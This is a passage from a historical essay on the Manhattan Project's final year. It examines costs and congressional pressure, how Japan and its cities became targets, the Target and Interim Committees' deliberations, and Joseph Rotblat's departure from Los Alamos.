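| July 1945 | 47 | 1,711 | 1.00 | 3.3 |
| August 1945 | 43 | 1,755 | 1.26 | 5.3 |

The uranium figures are for the last shipment date Wellerstein gives in each month. The plutonium figures are rougher, because he read them off a barely legible microfilm, and the metal took a week or more to reach Los Alamos.

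By the end of 1944, the project had spent about three-quarters of what it would spend by the end of July 1945. It had no separated plutonium and, if uranium shipments rose evenly over the winter, perhaps a fifth of the uranium needed for one bomb. Stopping then would have ended the project just before the plants began producing material in quantity.

The Army was also still adding capacity. In April 1945 Oak Ridge had about 32,000 construction workers, and operators were starting up sections of the gaseous diffusion plant as builders finished them. Average shipments of enriched uranium rose from 77 grams a day in November 1944 to 340 in the weeks before the Trinity test. Groves asked for another $195 million for construction in the year to June 1946, mainly to complete the Oak Ridge plants. Some of that capacity would have been of little use unless the war lasted into 1946 or the country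 wanted more bombs afterwards.

### Pressure from Congress

Most members of Congress funded the project without knowing what it was for. The Army took the money from two broad funds, one for its engineers and one called "Expediting Production". According to Groves's April memo, only four senators and the three leading members of the House officially knew the project's general purpose. The rest heard stories from their constituents about waste and expensive housing.

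Truman was one of those who complained. In 1944 he chaired a Senate committee that investigated war spending. It decided to inspect the Hanford site, but the War Department refused. On 10 March he wrote to Stimson that responsibility for any waste that an inquiry might have prevented "rests squarely on the War Department" (Makhijani, 1995, *"Always" the target?*). Thirteen months later, at the White House briefing, Groves noted that Truman, now president, "did not show any concern over the amount of funds being spent".

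The pressure had become serious by the following winter. In the War Department's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), written on 25 February, Under Secretary Robert Patterson warned Stimson of "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress. Patterson thought members were bound to discuss a project that employed 120,000 people and had an air of mystery. Two weeks earlier, he had told a House subcommittee in closed session that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far. He declined to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee did not object.

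Congressman Albert Engel was harder to satisfy. He sat on the subcommittee that handled the Army's budget, and Patterson had already talked him out of a visit the year before. On 24 February Patterson went to see Engel and two other congressmen, bringing Groves and Jack Madigan, another War Department official. Patterson told the congressmen he did not know what the project was himself, but that it was the Army's most secret and most important one, and that Bush and other very highly qualified people backed it. Engel said he had a duty to find out what the public's money was for and would demand an investigation unless he learned more.

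The War Department had only a few days to respond, because the House was due to debate the appropriations that Wednesday. Patterson recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of the costs of land, roads, housing and factories, and letting four carefully chosen members of Congress tour the two main plants. In April Truman approved a visit by a few members to one of the plants.

Engel's inquiry could have disrupted the project, but he was looking for waste and would not have raised the question of Germany. To argue that the bomb was no longer necessary, he would have had to know that the project was building a bomb and what Alsos had found at Strasbourg. His threat gave the War Department another reason to hurry, because a working weapon would be the best answer to a charge of waste.

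James Byrnes, who ran the Office of War Mobilization, warned Roosevelt in a memo on 3 March that the project would face "relentless investigation and criticism" if it failed. He also came closer than any other senior official to questioning whether it should go on at full scale. He suggested that scientists outside the project should review it, and that it might be possible to continue on a smaller scale. But he was worried that the bomb would not work, and did not argue that Germany's failure had made it unnecessary. Roosevelt died less than six weeks later. Groves assured Truman in the April memo that "the best available scientists and industrial leaders" had reviewed the key phases of the work.

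Byrnes put the spending at nearly $2 billion, three weeks after Patterson had told Congress it was $1.2 billion. Patterson's figure was already out of date, since the monthly accounts show that the project passed $1.2 billion in November 1944 and had spent $1.43 billion by the end of February. The accounts almost exactly match Groves's own total of $1,493 million to 31 March. Byrnes's figure was too high for money already spent, but he was probably using an estimate of expected spending like the one Groves made in April. Groves forecast a total of $1,950 million by 30 June, the end of the government's financial year. That forecast was also high, as the accounts show only $1,664 million spent by that date.

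### The cost of finishing

An official deciding in December 1944 whether to continue the project should have ignored the $1.3 billion already spent, a sunk cost that stopping would not recover. He needed to compare the money still to be spent with what it would buy.

Spending averaged $79 million a month in the last quarter of 1944, and the Army expected the first gun-type bomb around 1 August 1945, seven months away. At that rate, continuing until then would cost roughly $550 million. (The actual figure was $411 million, because spending fell.) If *p* is the chance that the bomb would work in time and *V* is what it would then be worth, continuing made sense as long as *p* × *V* was greater than $550 million.

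Wellerstein puts American spending on the whole war at about $300 billion. That is about $220 million a day over the roughly 1,350 days between Pearl Harbor and Japan's surrender, so the remaining cost of the bomb equaled two and a half days of war. An official who gave the bomb only an even chance of working could still expect it to repay that cost if success would shorten the war by five days.

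This estimate is too favourable to the bomb, because much war spending would have continued for a while after a surrender. If each day of peace saved only a tenth of the daily cost, then at even odds the bomb would have had to shorten the war by about fifty days. That was still plausible, because American planners expected the war to last well beyond August, with an invasion of Japan set for November 1945. The estimate leaves out the lives of soldiers and civilians on both sides. It also leaves out the dangers of a world with atomic weapons, which could have made *V* negative for someone who took them seriously enough.

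Past spending mattered in one legitimate way, because it had paid for plants that made the rest of the job cheaper. According to Gosling, Bush's report listed about $500 million of costs when Roosevelt approved full-scale production in December 1942. The actual cost was far higher, but by the end of 1944 the government could expect a bomb for about another $500 million. If a bomb had seemed worth that much in 1942 as a way to win the war, it could seem worth the same in 1944 without a German rival. In his April memo, Groves promised savings in lives and money but included no calculation of this kind.

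### Fear of an investigation

Officials also had a personal reason to finish the bomb. Makhijani quotes a remark by Madigan from Groves's memoirs: "If the project succeeds, there won't be any [congressional] investigation." If it failed, Madigan added, Congress would not investigate anything else.

For an official who expected to answer for the money, finishing the bomb was the best option even if it had become useless to the country. If he stopped the project in December 1944, he would certainly have to explain $1.3 billion of secret spending with no weapon to show for it. If he continued and the bomb failed, he would face much the same inquiry over a somewhat larger sum. If it worked, he would probably face none. The calculation in the last section could favor stopping, for example if Japan were about to surrender anyway, but an official who cared only about blame would still want to finish,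 and quickly.

He would also want the government to use the bomb, because a successful test in a desert might not satisfy Congress. In an essay reposted as *The Atomic Bombings Reconsidered* (2020), Bernstein asks how else Roosevelt could have justified spending some $2 billion, diverting scarce materials and bypassing Congress. He argues that the project might have looked like "a gigantic waste" without a dramatic demonstration of its value.

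It is hard to tell how much fear of blame influenced anyone, because in 1944 and 1945 officials who hoped to shorten the war also had reason to continue. Byrnes and Madigan clearly felt this fear. Groves may have too, since Wellerstein thinks he was relieved that Truman did not mind the cost. But Bush and the MAUD Committee had argued that the bomb might decide the war in 1941, when hardly any money had been spent, so fear of blame did not create that argument. It more likely discouraged officials from re-examining it. Makhijani goes further and calls the project "unstoppable" by late 1944, but this is a guess, since neither Roosevelt nor Truman tried to stop it.

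### Brewster's letter

Oswald Brewster, an engineer on the project, asked the government to stop. He worked on uranium separation for the Kellex Corporation, one of the project's main contractors, and had supported the race against Germany. On 24 May 1945, less than three weeks after the German surrender, he sent a letter of about 3,000 words through Army channels to Truman, Stimson and Byrnes. He risked arrest for breaching security, and later claimed that agents followed him and tapped his telephone, according to *The Amazing Saga of Manhattan Project Engineer*.

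Brewster argued that once the United States had used the bomb, the other great powers would not tolerate one country's monopoly of it after the war. He feared the "inevitable destruction of our present day civilization", in a passage quoted by the peace group VT WILPF Gathering. He did not dispute that the bomb might help to defeat Japan, but he thought the harm from having made it would be greater, so the low cost of finishing it was not a reason to do so.

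Stimson took Brewster's letter seriously and called it the "letter of an honest man". He shared some of Brewster's fears about the postwar world, but saw international control as the answer. A week after Brewster wrote, Stimson chaired a long meeting of the Interim Committee. Its members discussed the bomb's effect on Japan, future research and whether to inform the Soviet Union, and according to Burr they agreed on the kind of target to attack. Burr does not mention any discussion of halting the work. Brewster had written to the right people, but by then the first bomb was about ten weeks from use, and no senior official took up his proposal.

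### Was Groves racing against the end of the war?

The historian Stanley Goldberg argued that by 1945 General Groves was racing to finish before the war ended. On this view, if Japan surrendered before Groves had a bomb to drop, he would have to defend two enormous plants that had contributed nothing to victory. He therefore pushed to have both the uranium and the plutonium bomb ready, and used, while the fighting lasted. In *Groves and the Scientists*, Goldberg (1995) stressed that Groves saw the scientists' work as only one of many critical components. Much of the rest was construction and supply, so Groves, an Army engineer, could set the pace.

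Anders writes that Groves "ruthlessly bent all efforts" towards producing a weapon before the war was over. Wellerstein thinks that a delay of a few more months could easily have left the project without a bomb before an invasion of Japan or some other end to the war. In April Groves expected to have an implosion bomb ready for combat in late August, but the Army dropped one on 9 August. The next day he told Marshall that another would be ready ahead of schedule. Wellerstein discounts Groves's later claim that he had helped to halt the bombing, since the records from August show him doing all he could to get the next bomb ready quickly.

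However, Groves was already rushing the work before 1945. He had skipped the pilot plants and gone straight from laboratory research to full-scale factories long before Engel threatened an inquiry or Byrnes warned of one. Someone who sincerely believed the bomb would save American lives would have hurried just as much, so the speed of the work does not reveal Groves's motive.

The timetable shows no late rush to finish the uranium bomb either. In the summer of 1944, Groves promised it for about 1 August 1945, and he gave the same date in April 1945, when Germany was close to defeat. Los Alamos probably brought the implosion bomb forward because it had solved technical problems that made Groves pessimistic in the winter, and because Hanford's plutonium output rose steeply from May. Groves also planned for the project to continue after the fighting stopped. In his April memo, he requested $892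 million for the year to June 1946, noted that an earlier peace would bring "appreciable savings", and called for extensive work on better bombs after the war.

Goldberg is probably right that Groves feared finishing too late. But Groves could keep going without overruling anyone, because Stimson and both presidents had approved his plans or let them stand.

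## How did Japan become the target?

In May 1943, two years before Germany surrendered, the men who ran the Manhattan Project were already thinking of Japan as the target for the first bomb. They never formally ruled Germany out, and many of the project's scientists assumed that Germany was the target. But because the planners had Japan in mind so early, Germany's defeat did not force them to change their plans.

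### The minutes of 5 May 1943

The Military Policy Committee held the earliest known discussion of a target on 5 May 1943. Bush, Conant, Groves, Rear Admiral William Purnell and Major General Wilhelm Styer attended. According to the committee's *Minutes of Meetings*, the general view was that the first bomb would be best used against a Japanese fleet gathered in the harbour of Truk, a Pacific island base north of New Guinea. Styer suggested Tokyo. Someone answered that the bomb ought to land in water deep enough to prevent easy salvage if it failed to go off. The committee preferred the Japanese as a target because they "would not be so apt to secure" knowledge from a dud as the Germans would.

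This reasoning depended on the rival German bomb program. A dud in Germany might have given bomb material and a design to the scientists the Allies feared most. At the same meeting, the members also discussed the destruction of a heavy water plant in Norway. Makhijani sees this reasoning as a form of nuclear deterrence, but "deterrence" seems the wrong word because the minutes mention the risk of giving away knowledge and no fear of German retaliation.

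The discussion was short and came last among five decisions at a meeting mostly about plants, staff and contracts. Nobody there knew when a bomb would be ready or where the Japanese fleet would be by then, and Makhijani himself calls the discussion "a blue-sky exercise". The committee's choice of a naval officer, Commander William Parsons, as the best engineer to send to Los Alamos had more lasting effects. He went on to direct the work of turning the physicists' device into a bomb that an aircraft could drop.

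According to Malloy (2007), in *The Rules of Civilized Warfare*, Bush tried in June 1943 to interest Roosevelt in the possible use of the bomb against Japan or its fleet, and complained afterwards that he had failed. Bush wrote that he had tried to explain how the programme's emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind rather than Germany. His wording suggests that he did not think the May meeting had settled the matter.

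### Was the target "always" Japan?

Groves told Stimson in a memo of 23 April 1945 that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". By then Germany was two weeks from surrender, so no other target was left. The claim made the project's plans look more consistent than they may have been.

The choice of aircraft suggests that planners already had Japan in mind. Parsons settled on the B-29, a new American long-range bomber, in the second half of 1943. Hewlett and Anderson, the official historians, thought that planners aiming at Germany would hardly have picked "an aircraft never intended for the European theater". Makhijani adds that Britain's Lancaster bomber could have delivered the bomb in Europe. Some modified Lancasters carried a 22,000-pound bomb, and the two atomic bombs weighed about 9,000 and 10,000 pounds, by Burr's figures. The B-29's main advantage was its range of 3,000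 to 4,000 miles, which the planners needed only in the Pacific.

But the Army Air Forces also wanted the B-29 because it was American. When Groves told their commander, General Henry Arnold, in March 1944 that the British Lancaster had to be considered as a back-up, Arnold insisted that an American aeroplane should carry the bomb. He would probably have insisted on this for a German target too.

The lack of plans for Germany is stronger evidence. In August 1943 the Military Policy Committee thought that a bomb might be ready between the autumn of 1944 and 1 January 1945, early enough to use in Europe. The Allies expected heavy losses in and after the invasion of France, yet Makhijani found no sign of preparations to use an atomic bomb there. Malloy found only one mention of using it on Germany in documents written after May 1943. In July 1943 Conant suggested to Bush that they might drop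 it in retaliation if the Germans used radioactive poisons against Allied troops. The committee's August report also warned that Germany might get a bomb first, and that the Allies would then have to endure "the first punishing blows" before they could destroy the enemy. Both papers treated Germany as a target for retaliation. The planners discussed a first strike only against Japan, and the understanding that Roosevelt and Churchill wrote down at Hyde Park in September 1944 also named only the Japanese.

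The main evidence against Groves's claim that the target was always Japan is his own later account. Long after the war, he said that Roosevelt had raised the use of the bomb on Germany at their meeting of 30 December 1944, during the Battle of the Bulge. In the version reported in TIME's *The Bomb That Didn't Drop*, Roosevelt was "perfectly prepared" to order an atomic attack on Germany if it was needed to end the war there, and Groves promised him that "We can and will do it." There are reasons to doubt this account. Neither Groves's own note of the meeting nor Stimson's diary mentions Germany as a target, and according to the report Groves brought that day, a bomb would not be ready until about the beginning of August 1945. TIME presented the story as an answer to the charge that Americans had been willing to use the bomb on Asians but not on white Germans, so Groves had a motive to stress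 it. If the conversation took place, Roosevelt had not heard, or had not accepted, that the target was always Japan.

Paul Tibbets, who commanded the bomber crews and flew the aircraft that bombed Hiroshima, also recalled preparing for both targets. In September 1944, he said, General Uzal Ent ordered him to train a unit to drop atomic weapons "on both Europe and the Pacific", according to The Japan Times' *Nazis, Japan both A-bomb targets* (2002). Air & Space Forces Magazine also describes his assignment as covering targets in Germany and Japan. Tibbets was 87 and recalling an order from almost 58 years earlier, but it would have made sense, since nobody could be sure in September 1944 when Germany would surrender. The unit's later preparations suited the Pacific. *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the official history, says the crews went to Cuba in January 1945 to practise long flights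 over water. In February the Army chose a base for them on Tinian, an island within range of Japan.

Groves's claim that Japan was always the expected target is roughly right about the project's leaders from mid-1943, if "expected" means that they thought Japan a more likely target than Germany. "Always" is too strong, because the scientists who reviewed the project in 1941 judged the bomb's value by what it could do to Germany, and for at least part of 1944 a few senior men probably still thought an attack on Germany was possible.

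### What the scientists believed

In his 1995 article on the minutes, Makhijani argues that high-level planners assumed early, almost automatically, that they would use the bomb on Japanese forces, while the scientists building it believed they were in a race with Germany. That February he told several surviving scientists about the 1943 discussion. Hans Bethe, who had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, said he was "amazed" by both the conclusion and the reasons for it. He had believed that Germany was the first target until it surrendered, and said of that belief, "Obviously, it was wrong."

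Glenn Seaborg, who had led the team that first isolated plutonium, also recalled thinking in 1944 that Germany would be the target, though he acknowledged that this feeling may have faded as Germany's defeat approached. David Hawkins, Oppenheimer's assistant and the laboratory's historian, said the scientists had no idea that anyone had discussed Germany as a target and apparently rejected it.

Bethe may have conceded too much. He spoke of a "decision", but the committee had only recorded a general view about a weapon that did not yet exist. The discussion was not a new discovery either, since Hewlett and Anderson had mentioned it in their 1962 history. Malloy's documents show that by the autumn of 1943 Bethe himself was helping to calculate what an atomic bomb would do to an enemy fleet. He may never have asked whose fleet it was, or he may have forgotten the work.

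Makhijani asks how many scientists would have left in 1943 or 1944 if they had known that Japan might be the first target. He accepts that nobody can answer this, but Groves's secrecy rules clearly kept the question from coming up. Many scientists could go on thinking of the bomb as a defence against Hitler while officials planned for its use against Japan, which those scientists had never feared would build one.

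### From a fleet to a city

The 1943 committee had wanted to bomb warships. Malloy argues that the target changed to cities mainly because of technical choices at Los Alamos that officials in Washington did not fully understand.

Scientists at Los Alamos began to study attacks on fleets and harbours soon after the laboratory opened. Oppenheimer, Bethe and the mathematician John von Neumann calculated that the blast from a bomb exploding in the air would do little to ships, although its radiation would kill people within two-thirds of a mile. An underwater explosion might damage ships up to two miles away, but in a shallow harbour the distance might fall to 300 yards. By November 1943 Parsons's Ordnance Division was designing five weapons, some for use in the air and some under water. Its engineers discussed fitting the uranium bomb into the space of a torpedo and ran tests in a pond near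 the laboratory.

Oppenheimer thought this was too many designs. In December he proposed postponing the underwater bomb, which was harder to engineer. Parsons objected at first but gave in early in 1944. Apparently neither man consulted senior officials in Washington. They were under pressure to produce a usable weapon quickly, and a bomb that exploded in the air was the quickest to build.

That bomb was much better suited to a Japanese city, which was large, easy to find and full of light buildings, than to a small or strongly built target. Parsons told Groves in May 1944 that the plan was to drop it from about 30,000 feet and explode it well above the ground, at a height that would wreck the largest number of "structures (dwellings and factories)". An air burst spreads its blast over a wide area, which flattens light buildings but does much less to bunkers or warships. The aircraft had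 to fly high to escape the explosion, and from that height its crew would have trouble hitting anything small. With ordinary bombs, an air force could make up for poor aim by sending more aircraft, but Los Alamos would have only one or two atomic bombs to begin with.

Some people at the laboratory objected to using the bomb this way. In May 1944 Norman Ramsey, one of Parsons's deputies, asked whether the first bomb might be most useful as a demonstration in a more or less uninhabited place. In September Parsons wrote to Groves about "tender souls" who were appalled at the destruction the bomb might cause, and who suggested a staged test in an American desert with foreign observers if the war was already being won. Parsons thought this would be a "political and military fizzle" because the bomb would not go off a thousand feet above Times Square, where the destruction would be obvious. Oppenheimer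 told Groves that he completely agreed with Parsons that it was a fallacy to treat a test as the culmination of the laboratory's work.

Malloy uses this chronology to argue that the idea of atomic attacks on cities could not have come from the firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 and similar raids. Parsons was planning for cities as targets in the spring of 1944, before the American air forces turned to deliberate area bombing. The raids are often said to have accustomed American leaders to killing civilians, and they probably did make the atomic attacks easier to accept.

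He is less convincing if he means the design left officials almost no choice. An air burst could still be aimed at an arsenal, and Marshall later wanted to do that. Styer had also proposed Tokyo in May 1943, before Los Alamos made these decisions, so people in Washington had thought of bombing a city too. The technical work made a city the easy choice for those recommending a target in 1945.

### The Target Committee

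Groves ended up in charge of targets as well as production. In Groves and Freed (1963), an interview for a film, he recalled telling Marshall early in 1945 that it was time to plan the attack and asking for two staff officers to start the work. Marshall asked whether there was any reason Groves could not do it himself. Groves then appointed the Target Committee, made up of Army Air Forces officers and scientists, and told it that the first city had to be a military objective and large enough to contain all the damage, so that the full effect could be seen.

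The Target Committee first met on 27 April 1945, two days after Stimson and Groves briefed Truman, and again on 10 and 11 May in Oppenheimer's office. Derry and Ramsey's (1945) summary, *Target Committee Recommendations*, describes a good target as an important one in an urban area more than three miles across, which blast could damage effectively and which was likely to still be unbombed in August. The Air Forces were willing to reserve five places that met these conditions, sparing them from ordinary bombing.

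| Target | Grade | What the committee noted |
|---|---|---|
| Kyoto | AA | A million people; industries moving in from bombed cities; an intellectual centre whose people were "more apt to appreciate the significance" of the weapon |
| Hiroshima | AA | An army depot and port inside an industrial city; nearby hills might focus the blast; rivers made it a poor target for fire bombs |
| Yokohama | A | Aircraft works, docks and refineries, but divided by water and heavily defended by anti-aircraft guns |
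| Kokura Arsenal | A | One of Japan's largest arsenals, surrounded by urban industrial buildings |
| Niigata | B | A port of growing importance, with machine tool industries and oil refineries |

Those at the meeting recommended the first four, in that order. They also discussed bombing the emperor's palace in Tokyo, but decided not to recommend it and left any such attack to the authorities on military policy.

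The preference for size follows from geometry. Suppose that a bomb wrecks everything within a mile of the point below the explosion, and that the crew aims at the centre of a round city three miles across. The city's edge is a mile and a half from the aiming point, so the bomb can miss by half a mile and the whole area it wrecks will still be inside the city. The Kokura arsenal measured 4,100 by 2,000 feet. Its corners were less than half a mile (2,640 feet) from its centre, so the same miss in any direction would put the explosion outside it. Nearby buildings would still be damaged, but the arsenal would escape the very high pressures directly under the explosion, which Derry and Ramsey thought could destroy its more solid structures.

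Uncertainty about the yield had a limited effect on how far the damage would reach. In April Groves expected the uranium bomb to explode with the force of 8,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT, and the implosion bomb with 4,000 to 6,000. The distance at which blast reaches a given pressure grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so a 20,000-ton bomb does similar damage only about 1.7 times as far out as a 4,000-ton bomb. Even a weak bomb would do a great deal of damage to a wide spread of light buildings, but it might achieve little against a small, strong target if it also missed.

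At its last meeting, on 28 May, the committee chose Kyoto, Hiroshima and Niigata. It agreed that the exact aiming points would be chosen at the crews' base in the Pacific. According to Malloy, it also agreed to disregard the industrial areas as precise targets, because they were small and scattered around the edges of the cities. The crews were to try to place the first bomb in the centre of the chosen city. The committee was now willing to miss the factories in order to destroy more of the city, which went further than looking for a military target with a wide margin for error.

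### Stimson and Kyoto

Stimson had not yet seen these recommendations. On 16 May he had written to Truman that the rule of sparing civilians should apply "as far as possible to the use of any new weapons". Marshall had doubts too. On 29 May he told Stimson that the United States might first use the bomb against a "straight military" objective such as a large naval installation. If that failed, it could name several manufacturing centres, warn the people to leave, and then destroy one.

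On the morning of 30 May Stimson called Groves to his office. By Groves's account in the interview, Groves wanted to show Marshall the list first, but Stimson told him to telephone for it and have it brought across the river at once. While they waited, Groves said that Kyoto was the preferred target. Stimson immediately said he did not want it bombed, and spoke of its history as the ancient capital and a centre of Japanese culture. He told Groves that he was "the kingpin" on this matter. Then he opened the door to Marshall's office and told Marshall he did not like the list.

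Groves remembered the dispute as being only about Kyoto. But in a memo that day, quoted by Malloy, he wrote that Stimson and Marshall "did not approve the three targets we had selected, particularly Kyoto". Malloy reasonably infers that they objected to more than one city. If so, they only partly succeeded, since Hiroshima and Niigata stayed on the list.

Groves estimated that he asked for Kyoto as a target between six and twelve times. He asked once more by cable in July, while Stimson was at the Potsdam conference. Stimson refused again, and Truman agreed with him. Nagasaki replaced Kyoto, although the air planners did not consider Nagasaki's terrain ideal. After Japan surrendered, Groves told Stimson he was glad to have been overruled.

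Stimson overruled Groves on Kyoto in a single morning and held to his decision for two months. He had the same authority when he briefed Truman in April, but did not use it to question whether the work should continue. The Kyoto dispute makes it harder to argue that the project had grown too strong for its civilian superiors to control. Stimson intervened because he had strong views about Kyoto, and he had no comparable objection to finishing the bomb.

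### The Interim Committee's advice

The Interim Committee met on 31 May, the day after the argument over Kyoto. Stimson chaired the committee, and its other members included Bush, Conant, Byrnes and Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the Navy. Marshall and Groves attended, along with a scientific panel of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Arthur Compton and Ernest Lawrence. Truman had approved the committee mainly to consider the future of atomic energy, but the discussion turned to how to use the bomb on Japan.

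Over lunch some of them considered a demonstration. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate over How to Use the Bomb*, Lawrence suggested that a demonstration might persuade Japan to surrender. The others feared that the bomb might fail, or that the Japanese might move American prisoners into the area or shoot down the aircraft. They also thought that advance notice would weaken the shock. Oppenheimer and Groves said that the only real demonstration would be an attack on a target with buildings, as Parsons had argued the year before.

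The supply of bombs was also a problem. According to a study reprinted by the U.S. Army (1957), only two would be available by August, the number Groves estimated would be needed to end the war. The test in New Mexico would not prove that a bomb dropped from an aircraft would explode. These were serious objections to announcing a demonstration over Japan at a set time and place. They were weaker objections to inviting observers to an American desert, where no enemy could interfere. The case against that option rested on Oppenheimer's and Parsons's belief, which no one could test in advance, that nobody would be impressed enough.

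In the afternoon the committee discussed targets. Marshall, the clearest advocate of a purely military target, had left for another appointment. Stimson said that they could not concentrate on a civilian area but should try to make a profound psychological impression on as many people as possible. Conant then proposed a vital war plant with many workers, closely surrounded by their houses, and Stimson agreed.

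Three days before this apparent compromise between attacking a factory and attacking a city, the Target Committee had decided to aim for city centres and disregard the factories. Groves knew of that decision, but Malloy finds no evidence that he told Stimson or Conant. The crew that bombed Hiroshima aimed at a bridge in the middle of the city because they could easily recognise it from the air, and the explosion left the large war plants on the outskirts mostly untouched. In 1963, Groves still maintained that the aiming point had been a Japanese army headquarters.

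On 1 June the committee met executives from DuPont, Union Carbide and two other companies that had worked on the project. It then recommended unanimously that the United States use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible, on a military target surrounded by other buildings, and without warning about the nature of the weapon. Bard later changed his mind about the warning. That month, scientists in Chicago asked in the Franck Report for a demonstration, and Stimson sent the question to the scientific panel. The panel replied on 16 June that it could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The committee confirmed its advice on 21 June.

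Oppenheimer later said of the panel, "We didn't know beans about the military situation." Its members did not know whether Japan might surrender for other reasons or whether an invasion was inevitable. They were well qualified to judge what a test explosion would look like, but much less qualified to judge whether Japan would surrender. As far as the Army study could establish, Truman did not ask the military staffs for their views on using the bomb, and they did not offer any.

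Stimson took the committee's advice to Truman on 6 June. He said he wanted to hold the air force to precision bombing, partly because he did not want the United States to "get the reputation of outdoing Hitler in atrocities". He also feared that ordinary raids would destroy so much of Japan that the atomic bomb would lack "a fair background to show its strength". Truman laughed and said he understood. Stimson seems to have been sincere about both concerns, although the second meant he wanted an undamaged city to bomb.

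### The war that was still going on

Officials discussed all this while American forces were fighting on Okinawa, an island south of the Japanese mainland. On 18 June Truman asked his military chiefs what it would take to defeat Japan. The *Minutes of Meetings held at the White House on Monday, June 18* (1945) record about 41,700 Americans killed, wounded or missing on Okinawa, including Navy losses, and at least 81,000 Japanese killed or captured. On Iwo Jima, a much smaller island, there were 20,000 American casualties and 25,000 Japanese killed or captured.

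The chiefs wanted to invade Kyushu, the southernmost of Japan's main islands, on 1 November, with 766,700 assault troops against an expected 350,000 defenders. Marshall said that air power alone had not beaten Germany and would not beat Japan. In their memorandum, the chiefs gave no overall casualty estimate but suggested that casualties in the first thirty days should not exceed those of the campaign for Luzon in the Philippines, about 31,000. Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, pointed out that the troops on Okinawa had suffered 35 per cent casualties and proposed applying that rate to Kyushu. This would mean about 268,000 casualties, though the minutes do not include that figure. Admiral Ernest King thought the comparison too gloomy, because the troops could land on three fronts and would have more room to manoeuvre. Truman approved the Kyushu plan and postponed the decision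 on any later landing near Tokyo.

To the men at that meeting who knew about the bomb, the end of the German threat was a poor reason to abandon it. They had just agreed to send more than three-quarters of a million troops into an invasion, and a weapon that might make it unnecessary was weeks from its first test. Groves gave critics a similar answer after the war, adding that the United States had been losing "about 250 men a day in the Pacific". At that rate, it would have lost nearly 25,000 between Germany's surrender and Japan's.

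Groves also spoke of 250,000 to a million casualties in an invasion, but the upper end is far above any figure in the June minutes. General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the Army in the Pacific, expected "practically no losses in ground troops" in the months before the landing, according to a telegram that Marshall read aloud at the meeting. The daily rate was therefore likely to fall after Okinawa, at least on land, though airmen and sailors would go on dying. So would prisoners of war and civilians under Japanese occupation, whom Groves left out. Waiting a few weeks in August to try a warning or a different surrender offer might have led to fewer American deaths than he implied.

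Some senior officers also doubted the invasion was necessary. Leahy and King believed blockade and bombing could defeat Japan, and Leahy told Truman that insisting on unconditional surrender might only make the Japanese desperate and increase casualties. If they were right, the bomb would have saved fewer lives than its supporters expected. But blockade and bombing would have killed many people too, and nobody in June could say how long they would take.

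The continuing war with Japan was a strong reason to finish the bomb but a weaker reason to use it as the United States did, because the war did not require a target in the middle of a city or an attack without warning. Scientists who had joined only because they were afraid of Hitler also found the war with Japan a less compelling reason to keep working.

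## Why did Joseph Rotblat leave?

Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in December 1944. He said he left because he had joined the project to deter Hitler from using an atomic bomb, and had learned that Hitler would not have one. This explanation is probably true, but he did not publish it until 1985, in the article "Leaving the Bomb Project" for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and historians have since found reasons to think it incomplete. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reprints much of the article as *Rotblat Account*.

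### A bomb to deter Hitler

In early 1939, when Rotblat was a physicist in Warsaw, his fission experiments gave him the idea of a bomb. He calculated that a chain reaction could release its energy in less than a millionth of a second. He tried to put the idea out of his mind because he thought scientists had no business making weapons of mass destruction, according to the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*. But he kept worrying that German scientists might have fewer scruples.

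That April he moved to Liverpool to work under James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron. On a visit to Warsaw in August, Rotblat showed his calculations to his former professor, Ludwik Wertenstein, and asked whether he should work on such a weapon. Wertenstein said he would never do it himself but would not advise Rotblat either way. Rotblat got back to Liverpool two days before the war began, and Germany overran Poland within weeks. "My scruples were finally overcome," he wrote, in a passage that Secular Solstice's *Joseph Rotblat on the Development of Nuclear Weapons* reprints.

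Rotblat reasoned that if Hitler had a bomb, the only way to stop him using it would be to have one too and threaten to retaliate. This was a narrower reason than Bush or the MAUD Committee had given. It justified building a bomb but not dropping one first, and it no longer applied once Germany had given up trying to build one. Unlike Groves, Rotblat therefore had to change his plans when he heard the news about Germany.

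Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the Manhattan Project, brought Rotblat to Los Alamos early in 1944. Rotblat joined the group that ran the cyclotron and measured the gamma rays that accompany fission. He soon began to doubt that he needed to be there. The Americans were putting enormous resources into the bomb, their factories were untouched by the war, and they were still far from finishing. Germany was losing the war and seemed very unlikely to build a bomb sooner. Anyone at the laboratory could have inferred this without secret intelligence. Rotblat kept working because he could not rule out that the Germans had found a shortcut.

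### The dinner with Groves

Rotblat lodged at first with the Chadwicks, and Groves often came to dinner when he visited the laboratory. Rotblat wrote that at one of these dinners, in March 1944, Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was, of course, to subdue the Soviets. "Whatever his exact words," Rotblat wrote, "his real meaning was clear." Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting the Germans, and he felt that Groves was betraying an ally.

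Rotblat later remembered Groves's remark a little differently. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* (1989), he told the historian Martin Sherwin that Groves had said one purpose of the project was to subdue the Russians. That is a much weaker claim, since a bomb could have that purpose and still be meant for Germany or Japan. There seems to be no other witness. Rotblat said that neither he nor Chadwick answered Groves, and that the only colleague he might have told was the physicist Martin Deutsch.

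Norris, Groves's biographer, checked the date of the dinner against Groves's appointment book and posted the result in a comment on Wellerstein's *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (2012). Groves went to Los Alamos nine times in 1944, including 1–3 March and 25–29 March. Rotblat was in Groves's office in Washington on 25 February and had not yet travelled to New Mexico, so Norris thinks the dinner more likely took place during the later visit. So the dinner could have happened when Rotblat said it did. But Rotblat got at least one other date wrong, since he told Sherwin he had reached Los Alamos in January, which the appointment book contradicts.

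Andrew Brown, Rotblat's biographer, finds it plausible that Groves made the remark. Wellerstein agrees, though he finds the story almost "too perfect". Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded the Soviet Union as the enemy almost from the start, which makes the story easier to believe. Brown has also suggested that Groves was testing Rotblat's loyalty. That would explain why he said something so indiscreet to a Polish citizen he had first interviewed a month earlier, but he may just have been talking freely at a friend's table.

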